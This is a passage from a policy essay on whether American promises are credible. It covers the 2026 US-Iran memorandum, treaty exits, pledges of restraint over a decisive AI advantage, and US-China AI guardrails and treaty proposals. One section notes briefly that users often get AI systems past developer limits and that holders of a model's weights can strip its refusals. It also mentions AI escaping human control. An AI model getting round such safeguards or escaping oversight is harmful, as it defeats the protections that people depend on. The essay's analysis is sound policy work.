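This is the up-front benefit that past actions theory predicts, in sharp contrast with 2015. But Iran was also in a better position to insist on it, because its closure of the strait had driven up prices in an American election year. A government with such leverage asks for early benefits whether or not it trusts the other side. Both sides' first steps were also easy to reverse, since Washington could cancel the waivers and Iran could close the strait again. According to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the waivers covered only the 60 days of talks, with much larger economic benefits to follow a final deal. Iran was trying to get both a small certain benefit and a large uncertain one, rather than giving up the second for the first.

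Iran's handling of its uranium is harder to explain by leverage alone. Iran sent its stockpile abroad in 2015, but the 2026 memorandum set dilution inside Iran, under inspection, as the minimum. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that none of it would go to another country. If Iran dilutes the uranium at home and Washington then breaks its word, Iran can enrich it again, provided it still has working centrifuges. It couldn't do that if the uranium were in Russia. Keeping the material made Iran a target, so refusing to export it looks like a real hedge against another broken promise. The refusal may have been negotiable, though, since the draft that i24NEWS described in October included a possible transfer abroad, with China and Russia as guarantors of the agreement.

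The role of guarantors also suggests that Iran wanted more than an American signature, although China and Russia were parties to the 2015 deal and couldn't keep the United States in it. Under the memorandum, a binding UN Security Council resolution will also endorse the final deal. The Council endorsed the 2015 deal too, but Washington didn't think that resolution obliged it to stay. Perhaps the word "binding" was meant to make that obligation explicit.

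The terms of 2026 moderately support the view that rivals judge credibility by a state's record, though by then the relevant record was mostly one of attacks during negotiations. The clearest sign is the first paragraph of the memorandum, in which each side promises not to start another war and to refrain from "the threat or use of force." That is an assurance in the strict sense, and Iran had little need to ask for one in 2015.

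Within two weeks of the assurance, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Which government broke the promise depends on who launched the drones, and each will presumably judge the other accordingly. Their negotiators still met again in Doha at the end of June, but heavier fighting resumed in July.

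*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes the conflict by November as a frozen war of rival blockades. JD Vance, the American vice president, had written to propose direct talks. Iran called the letter positive and said its conditions were clear. On 12 November Trump announced that he didn't need a deal, because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" He was arguing from present power. A government in Tehran that judged him only by present interests would have had as much reason to doubt his next promise as one that remembered the American exit in 2018.

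## Why a promise about future AI power is hard to believe

When Iran negotiated with Washington, it could see roughly how strong the United States was. An American promise about advanced AI is harder to judge because it concerns what the United States would do with power it doesn't yet have. Patell and Guest (2026) asked in *Demonstrating Restraint* whether such a promise could ever be credible.

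Patell and Guest consider the possibility that the United States builds AI systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. A small lead might grow quickly, since such systems could help build their successors. A rival might then fear that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcome and keep doing so. At worst, the United States could use it to destroy the rival as an independent state, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". To avoid this, the rival might sabotage or bomb American data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war.

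Washington could try to prevent such an attack with a restraint pledge, a promise not to use its lead to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest argue that this would serve American interests, because a war with a major power would be terrible even if the United States won. They also think it matters little that American companies, rather than the government, build the most advanced systems. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

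### Whether AI could give a decisive advantage

Nobody knows whether a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would require being able to attack a nuclear-armed state without suffering disastrous retaliation. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AI could make this possible. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, and the other side could add decoys. A perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because a rival could smuggle bombs into the country. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons already protect North Korea from countries with vastly larger economies.

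The lead might also be short, because companies can't currently stop foreign governments from stealing their models (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against Racing to AGI*, 2025). But the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

Fearon's argument seems stronger for now, but a rival could be wrong about the technology and still attack. As Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Leaders may find this hard to judge accurately because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is ahead.

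The rival's fear of being overpowered depends on three probabilities. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that Washington would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance that the United States gains such an advantage and abuses it. A pledge of restraint can lower only the last probability.

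### The power shift problem

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why two states might fight even if neither has misjudged the other. Suppose they are dividing a territory, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each has a 50% chance of winning today, so each can expect 40% of the original value by fighting. A lasting split of 55% to 45% would be better for both.

Now suppose that one state's chance of winning is about to rise to 90%. It could then expect 72% by fighting, so it won't settle for 55%, whatever it promised earlier. The declining state can keep at most 28% if it waits but can expect 40% if it fights now, so it fights. Even an offer of the whole territory in the meantime wouldn't be enough for a government that cares about the long run.

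If the rising state's chance of winning increased only to 60%, it could later expect 48% from a war. That would leave 52% for the declining state, which would have no reason to fight. With these numbers, war becomes worthwhile for the declining state only when the shift is larger than 25 percentage points, because with smaller shifts both sides still have too much to lose from fighting.

Both states would welcome a binding guarantee. But Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state became dominant. A good reputation doesn't solve the problem, because in Powell's model the states already know everything about each other. Even a state that had never broken a promise would demand the 72%, unless it valued its reputation more than the extra territory.

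This is the power shift problem, and Patell and Guest think AI would make it unusually severe, for two reasons. The way the United States behaves today, when other countries can retaliate, may be a poor guide to how it would behave if they couldn't. And a penalty that seems large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

Powell's argument allows for large shifts that don't lead to war. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government can decide not to make. A government wouldn't make the investment if rivals could see it clearly, because they would attack to stop it. On this theory, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. Letting rivals inspect AI projects might therefore help prevent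 war, but the theory fits AI imperfectly because companies have strong commercial reasons to build more capable systems, whether or not their government wants a military advantage.

### The type shift problem and the rival's threshold

In the type shift problem, a rival might be sure that the current president would never abuse a decisive advantage and still worry about the next one. Patell and Guest add that the same leaders might become more aggressive as domination became more achievable.

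In their model, a rival should take preventive action when its expected loss from waiting is greater than its loss from acting. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by acting and 100 if it were overpowered. Its expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance of being overpowered, so it should act when it puts that chance above 20%.

Whether a record of broken agreements matters depends on how close the rival already is to this threshold. If the record raises its estimate from 10% to 15%, its expected loss from waiting rises from 10 to 15, which is still less than 20, so it waits. If the record raises the estimate from 15% to 25%, or even from 18% to 22%, the rival acts. In the earlier calculation, the estimate would rise from 15% to 25% if the rival came to see the chance that Washington would abuse its advantage as about 83% instead of 50%.

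Changes of government can also push a rival over the threshold for acting. Suppose it trusts the current government completely but sees a 10% chance that any later one would abuse the advantage. The chance that at least one of the next two would do so is 19%, which is below the threshold, so the rival waits. A third government raises the chance to 27%, which is enough for the rival to act. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how long it expects the American lead to last. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs the pledge to hold only until then.

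This example assumes that preventive action always works. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40%, because the rival would lose the same 20 by acting but get half the protection.

### Why current calculus theory offers little comfort

If rivals judge credibility by present power and interests, as Press argues, Washington's past withdrawals from treaties shouldn't count against a pledge of restraint. But a rival still has to predict how the United States will act once it is far stronger, which depends on what it will then be able and want to do.

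The United States would, by assumption, be able to overpower the rival. It might also want to, because it could permanently remove a nuclear-armed competitor that might otherwise build equally powerful AI and become a threat again. The United States would then meet Press's conditions for a credible threat, enough power and a strong interest, even if it had never threatened anyone.

Rivals also have reasons to expect restraint. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington might rather outgrow its rivals peacefully and keep its good name than rule the world as a tyrant. A country that AI had made immensely rich might have little to gain from conquest. But no state has ever had this much power, so a rival has hardly any evidence about what such a state would want.

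The American record is part of that evidence, which is one way it could matter even to a rival that cares only about interests. But it is weak evidence, because other states could still punish the United States during the period it covers. The experiment by Cebul and colleagues has a similar limit, since China's superiority in it was only regional.

### Why paying a price may not help

A sunk cost, such as the expense of mobilizing troops, makes a state's message more believable when only a sincere state would pay it.

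Patell and Guest show that incurring a sunk cost does not make a pledge of restraint credible. The table below illustrates their argument with invented numbers. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 50 worse off, and the rival will attack unless the United States incurs the sunk cost. A restrained United States would gain nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive one would gain 200.

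| Sunk cost | Restrained state's result if it pays | Aggressive state's result if it pays | Result of refusing and being attacked | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −30 | +170 | −50 | Both |
| 100 | −100 | +100 | −50 | Only the aggressive state |
| 260 | −260 | −60 | −50 | Neither |

An aggressive state would pay any price that a restrained state would pay to avoid a war, so payment can't show that a state is restrained. The aggressive state always has more to gain from avoiding the war, because it expects to dominate its rival later. At a price of 100, the rival should even take payment as a sign of aggression. Costs that come due later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same weakness if the state has to pay them whatever it does.

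Tying hands, by contrast, penalizes a state only if it breaks its promise. In the example, a penalty of 200 or more would stop even an aggressive United States from abusing its advantage, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of state it faced. But Patell and Guest doubt that public promises could create such a large penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they might have no way to punish a state that could overpower them all.

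Some of the measures that Patell and Guest think Washington could adopt soon would make this penalty a little larger. For example, Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, and could oversee secret weapons programmes more closely. The wording would matter, because a strike by AI-designed weapons might take a few hours and involve no soldiers. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that lasted more than a week and involved members of the armed forces. Measures like these could also alarm a rival by suggesting that new weapons were coming.

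### Putting something valuable in other hands

Breaking a promise might damage only the United States' reputation, so it could place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it threatened a rival's survival. The rival wouldn't have to trust American intentions, as long as the deposit was worth more to the United States than what it would gain from domination.

The first of three difficulties Patell and Guest raise is that if the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. They suggest depositing AI chips instead of money. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

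The second difficulty is deciding how much to deposit. A deposit equal to a tenth of today's American economy would be only a hundredth of the economy if AI made it ten times larger. The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, but a deposit large enough to stop an aggressive government might be too large for any government to accept.

Third, a state with overwhelming power might take its assets back. The host could destroy the assets as soon as the United States attacked the rival, so it would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder than striking one, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a state with a decisive advantage.

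### Technical limits on AI and weapons

The United States could also try to make itself unable to trample a rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that lack particular abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that refuse to use them against another country even when the American government asks. As a modest first step, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Special hardware might also enforce limits on what AI systems can do, but it could take several years to develop.

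There are many possible ways around the guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove its trained refusals. A system with no dangerous abilities of its own might still help scientists invent something the armed forces could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider making each system pass its limits on to the next, but this could make it harder for people to correct a system that had gone wrong.

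A rival would have to check all this from outside. Inspecting the known systems wouldn't be enough, because the United States might have trained another one in a secret data centre. To rule that out, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing hardware throughout the country.

Weapons could also have built-in limits. Patell and Guest describe "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. The United States might fake an attack to unlock them, and a rival might disguise a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that switches itself off inside a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location. But neither kind would reassure anyone if the United States kept a large arsenal of ordinary weapons.

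Their last proposal would automatically punish the United States for striking first, for instance by cutting the power to important military data centres. They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which a complaint to the UN Security Council would bring sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty could do great damage if a false alarm triggered it, but a penalty that Washington could cancel would offer little protection.

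These measures would let rivals rely on inspections and machinery instead of trusting American intentions. That is an improvement, since a rival can examine technical safeguards more easily than a future president's character. But inspection methods are immature, and Patell and Guest themselves think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today. They also say it is far from obvious that the country should accept them.

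### Whether a rival would attack, and whether anything could reassure it

All this effort would be unnecessary if no rival was going to attack anyway. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, examined six ways AI could contribute to war and concluded that it probably wouldn't. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) gives practical reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme. Neither could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious moment to start one.

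Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case it would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

In the threshold example, these arguments imply that preventive action would bring the rival a larger loss or be less likely to work. If attacking meant a loss of 80 and worked half the time, the rival's expected loss would be 130, which is the 80 plus half of the 100 it would lose if overpowered. Waiting would lose it at most 100, even if it was certain to be overpowered. It would therefore never attack, and Washington would not need a pledge to prevent an attack.

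Rendall and colleagues accept many of these doubts and add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. Sabotage also demands much less of a government than war does, so the threshold for it may be much lower.

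Other writers think the danger is real but that no promise could reduce it. Patell and Guest quote Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a formal model in which the loser of the race is completely dominated and can't retaliate.

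The paper's formula for a nuclear standoff shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose an attacker loses 10 by carrying out a first strike and 1,000 if the other side retaliates. If the strike has a 50% chance of disarming the other side, the prize must be worth 1,020 to justify it. If the chance is 99%, a prize of about 20 is enough. Fearon argues that no government could be anywhere near 99% sure of disarming the other side.

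Patell and Guest concede to the pessimists that their own measures probably wouldn't completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use this advantage to trample others. But they think a real rival would be much less certain, so Washington might only have to keep the rival's fear below the threshold.

Mueller expects even this to work slowly. A suspicious government can nearly always find some action or remark that confirms its suspicions, and a period of restraint may not change its mind much. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, which would help even if a rival believed nothing Washington said. This conflicts with reassurance in one respect, because the United States could reassure a rival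 by leaving its data centres open to attack, but it would then have less protection if the reassurance failed.

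## Whether the exits should count against an American AI pledge

If a rival is already close to taking preventive action, a small loss of trust in Washington could be enough to make it act. The American exits are an obvious reason to trust Washington less. But leaving a missile treaty or a climate agreement is very different from using superhuman AI to destroy another state, and it isn't clear how much a rival can infer from the exits about whether the United States would do that.

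### The case for counting them

The exits show that American presidents can abandon commitments on their own, and this would apply to an AI pledge too. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties each needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before the United States could join, but presidents left all three without asking Congress for a vote. An AI pledge would probably be even easier to abandon, because American promises to Beijing about AI have so far been statements by presidents and their officials, which a successor can drop without giving notice.

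Presidents also undo their predecessors' work. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping took their countries into the Paris climate agreement together in September 2016. The United States left in November 2020 under Trump, returned in February 2021 under Biden, and left again in January 2026 under Trump. Two Republicans, Bush and Trump, made all the main exits since 2002, so a rival might trust a Democrat's pledge more. But the president's party doesn't matter much if the pledge has to last for decades, because the parties have alternated in the White House throughout this period.

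Leaving agreements has also had only minor consequences. Schmidt found a modest fall in later ratifications, which is unlikely to stop a president who thinks an agreement is bad for the country.

But a rival could already know before these exits that an American president can end a treaty alone. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court threw the case out a year later. Chinese leaders have therefore known about this power for almost half a century, and they benefited from Carter's use of it. They could learn only how readily presidents use it from the exits since 2002.

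Rivals should also learn less from each new exit. In the worked example, an ordinary exit cut the rival's forecast for the next promise from 75% to 54%. A second by the same government would cut it to 43% and a third to 41%, because by then the rival is nearly certain that it faces an opportunist. If Beijing already sees Washington as an opportunist, another exit will hardly change its opinion.

### The case against

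An AI pledge would differ from every agreement the United States has left, because it would concern the survival of a nuclear-armed state. Breaking it could start a nuclear war, whereas leaving the Paris agreement lost Washington some goodwill. Downs and Jones would expect a state to keep a commitment it values that highly even if it drops many lesser ones.

The power shift problem is another reason not to count the exits against the pledge, since even a government with a perfect record might break its promise if the temptation were strong enough. But even if the record is irrelevant, the pledge may not be credible.

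Some exits also had a good excuse, since they were responses to alleged Russian violations, so they should have done little damage to trust in Washington. A future president might find a similar excuse for dropping an AI pledge. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the White House, in a memo, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If Washington made its pledge conditional on Chinese good behaviour, a president could cite accusations like this one as grounds for abandoning it.

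A rival may also have better evidence than history for predicting how powerful American AI will become. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and spies and trade records can help trace the chips. This evidence helps the rival estimate the chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. But the same data centre could serve a restrained government or an aggressive one, so the rival still needs evidence of how the United States behaves to estimate the chance that it would abuse that advantage.

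The exits show that the United States dislikes being constrained, but a rival worried about survival should probably care more about when Washington has used force. The United States attacked Iran during negotiations, and it intervened against Qaddafi after giving him assurances. Both cases are much more relevant to what an AI pledge would promise than the exit from Open Skies. More reassuringly, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. However, its early arsenal was small and might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

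On balance, the exits are good evidence about how long an AI pledge would last but poor evidence about whether the United States would try to destroy a rival. They should worry a rival that expects a long American lead more than one that expects to catch up in two years, because a pledge that has to last only two years would face at most one presidential election.

### Which exits matter to China

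China is the likeliest audience for an AI pledge, and it experienced the exits differently from Russia and Iran.

| Agreement | China's position | How the American exit affected China |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Outsider | The United States could build missile defences that might stop Chinese warheads |
| Iran nuclear deal | Party | Chinese companies trading with Iran again risked American sanctions |
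| INF Treaty | Outsider | The United States could base medium-range missiles on land in Asia |
| Open Skies Treaty | Outsider | Hardly at all |
| Paris climate agreement | Party | China lost a major partner in cutting emissions |

Schmidt argues that governments react mainly to what they experience themselves. If so, only the exits from the Iran deal and the Paris agreement should have affected Beijing's trust much. Schmidt also found that leaving environmental treaties had a weaker effect on cooperation in other fields, so the Paris exits probably had little effect on Beijing's view of American security promises.

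The Iran deal is more relevant. Washington owed the sanctions relief to Iran, but China helped negotiate the deal and still suffers from its collapse. Axios reports that the Treasury sanctioned several Chinese refineries in 2026 for buying Iranian oil, and that Beijing ordered companies not to comply. Chinese officials therefore have more reason to remember this exit than most outsiders.

The ABM and INF exits harmed China without breaking any promise to it. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of Russia and the United States at more than 5,000 each. A defence that could stop 100 warheads would worry a country with 600 much more than one with 5,000. In April 2024 the US Army sent the Philippines a medium-range missile launcher that the INF Treaty would have forbidden, and China protested.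 Beijing can fear these weapons without concluding anything about American promises.

Promises that Washington made directly to Beijing may matter more than any of the five exits. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. It has kept selling arms there, and Beijing accuses it of breaking its word. Washington replies that its intention always depended on China handling the dispute peacefully. Like a restraint pledge, the communiqué was a statement by the American executive about its own military policy, with no inspections and no end date. If direct experience counts most, Chinese officials judging an AI pledge should think of the Taiwan arms sales well before the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty.

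### What the two governments have promised about AI

Since 2023 the two governments have made several small promises to each other about AI, which allow a partial test of the two theories. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, trace the talks to November 2023, when both sides accepted the need for them. Officials met in Geneva six months later. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording comes from Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

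Biden had only two months left in office. If Chinese leaders cared mainly about whether an American promise would outlast the president who made it, they had little reason to want this one. But the agreement required almost nothing of them, so they could accept it without trusting him.

The idea survived the change of president. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese government's account of the talks said that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan also quotes the American account, which announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange of views was due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in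 a crisis.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed AI guardrails were good. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Unlike the first promise, the second would seem to let an AI system launch a minor operation by itself, and it doesn't define "minor".

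A promise this vague is a poor test of a government's reliability. Because nobody has defined the guardrail, neither side can clearly break its word, and each learns little when the other appears to keep it. Liu makes a similar point in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* about the leaders' meeting in May, which produced "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it.

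Lonergan points out that the September measures include no way to enforce or verify them and wouldn't change the balance of AI power. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make an accident or misunderstanding less likely to start a war.

China's present interests explain its participation well. Neither China nor the United States wants an AI system to start a nuclear war, or the other side to mistake a malfunction for an attack. China agreed to the incident channel in the same year that the United States left the Paris agreement for the second time and attacked Iran during talks, so the American record did not stop it from making a deal. But the deal required too little trust to show how much China trusts the United States. The extension of New START is limited evidence about Russia for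 the same reason.

Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department also further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. These restrictions broke none of the US promises to China on AI, because none of them covered chips.

Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, but he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington is willing to discuss accidents while trying to stay ahead. That gives China more reason to expect a decisive American advantage, whatever it thinks of the American treaty record.

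### What analysts blame for the distrust

Analysts in both countries mostly point to present rivalry and chip controls. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Camp and Bachman list competition, disagreement over the role of the United Nations, and differences in values as the main obstacles to cooperation, but not the treaty exits. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicts that the two governments will manage tensions and test each other's commitments while the rivalry continues unchanged.

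In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which they thought would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. A research centre at Fudan University (2026), however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

Others worry about how long the good relations will last. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Taken literally, this assurance expires when either of them leaves office. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, had told ABC News in September that the new working-level talks looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)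 reports that analysts saw shifting politics in Washington, the chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal as dangers to the relationship. The worry about Washington's politics is the closest any of these observers comes to the institutional case for counting the exits.

These opinions are only weak evidence that the record doesn't matter. American analysts can't tell us what Chinese leaders privately believe, and Chinese commentators have a reason to complain about chip controls, since they want Washington to lift them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's objection to Press's archival evidence applies here too, because an official who calls Washington a determined rival may have reached that view by watching it for 20 years. Export controls are also partly a matter of Washington's record, as it has tightened them repeatedly since October 2022. Still, if the treaty exits were the main obstacle, some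 of these analysts would probably have said so.

### Making an exit harder

Congress could pass a law to protect an AI pledge from the next president. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI pledge would address doubts raised by the earlier exits, because presidents made those exits alone.

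The Open Skies exit shows how such a law can fail. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then declared the requirement unconstitutional. A president could also break a restraint pledge without withdrawing from it, by ordering an attack. The law would therefore have to limit the use of force as well as formal withdrawal, as some of Patell and Guest's proposals would.

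Legislation does little to ease doubts about how the United States would use future power. If the country became dominant, Congress might want to use that dominance as much as the president did, and could repeal the law.

### Agreeing on warning signs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could still make a useful agreement. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If these signs showed that safeguards could not keep up with an approaching dangerous ability, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

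Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants detection to be likely enough, and the penalty heavy enough, that complying is the better choice. Suppose cheating gains a government 10 and getting caught brings a penalty of 40. The government should comply if it sees more than a 25% chance of getting caught. But if cheating could bring a decisive advantage worth 1,000, a penalty of 40 wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

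Because each side can check what the other is doing now, an agreement of this kind can make up for a bad record while the gains from cheating are still modest. It is less useful against domination. Wagman is mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control or helps cause a biological or cyber catastrophe, so an American system that could disarm China while obeying its owners perfectly might trigger few of the warning signs. For a rival that fears domination, the most useful signs would be those that track computing power and automated research.

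### The Scher proposal and its terms for leaving

Verification could also support limits on AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

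The draft bans any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Any computing power equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would watch the larger clusters. Washington and Beijing would each receive all the monitoring data and check it with their own intelligence services.

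Under a restraint pledge, one state can pull far ahead and the others are asked to trust it, whereas this treaty is meant to stop any state from pulling far ahead. If it worked, it would directly address doubts about future power. The United States would have to give up its present lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They also think neither government is worried enough to sign.

Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if every member of the treaty's Executive Council consented. The United States and China would be the council's first two members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The technology for monitoring chips from a distance is also immature, so inspectors would probably need to be on site.

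Better algorithms would make the job harder each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a system that needs a cluster of 27,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the annual reduction at about sixfold, which would cut the number to 125. The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms too, but a secret research group is harder to find than a data centre.

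The draft would let a state leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The ABM and INF treaties had almost the same clause, and it didn't stop Bush or Trump from withdrawing, because the departing state judges for itself whether its interests are in danger. But the draft makes leaving much less attractive. The departing state would have to give 12 months' notice, twice as long as those treaties required, and during that time hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Even after it left, other members could use sabotage or force to stop it from building superintelligence. Under similar terms, Bush would have had to give up the means of building a missile defence before leaving the ABM Treaty.

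These terms address doubts about the record, because they remove most of what a president could gain by leaving. But they would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. An American president might also refuse to hand over the chips, and the other members could credibly threaten force only while they were still strong enough to use it. The treaty would help preserve that strength by holding AI back everywhere, but it would also leave existing chips in place, so a government that broke out might resume training quickly.

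The paper lists stronger safeguards for governments worried about withdrawal. One is a switch inside each large chip cluster that would let the other country shut the cluster down permanently. Another is a lock that stops new chips from working unless several countries keep approving their use. The paper also suggests placing important equipment in third countries, which is similar to Patell and Guest's escrow proposal.

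A reliable switch would reassure China about both America's record and its future power, since China could shut the clusters down no matter who was president. But China could also use the switch to cripple American industry during a dispute over Taiwan, and each government would worry that the other had secretly disabled its switch. Neither is likely to accept this arrangement soon. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

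### Short reciprocal steps

The two governments can start with much smaller commitments. In September they extended their trade truce by only two months, and Ng reports that it now runs until 10 January 2027. With extensions this short, each side risks little if the other stops cooperating. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build more mutual trust.

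Scher and colleagues describe a series of steps that might lead to their treaty. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration banning certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They would also start to track chips, share some information and develop ways to verify later limits. The incident channel and the agreement on military decisions resemble parts of this first stage, although the leaders have agreed to far less.

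Small steps work well against doubts about a state's record, because they give each side fresh evidence and let it stop before it has lost much. They work less well against doubts about future power. Suppose a state can gain 12 by cheating once, and each later step of cooperation is worth 5 to it. The state cooperates when ten steps remain, because cheating would forfeit 50, but it cheats when two remain, because it would then forfeit only 10.

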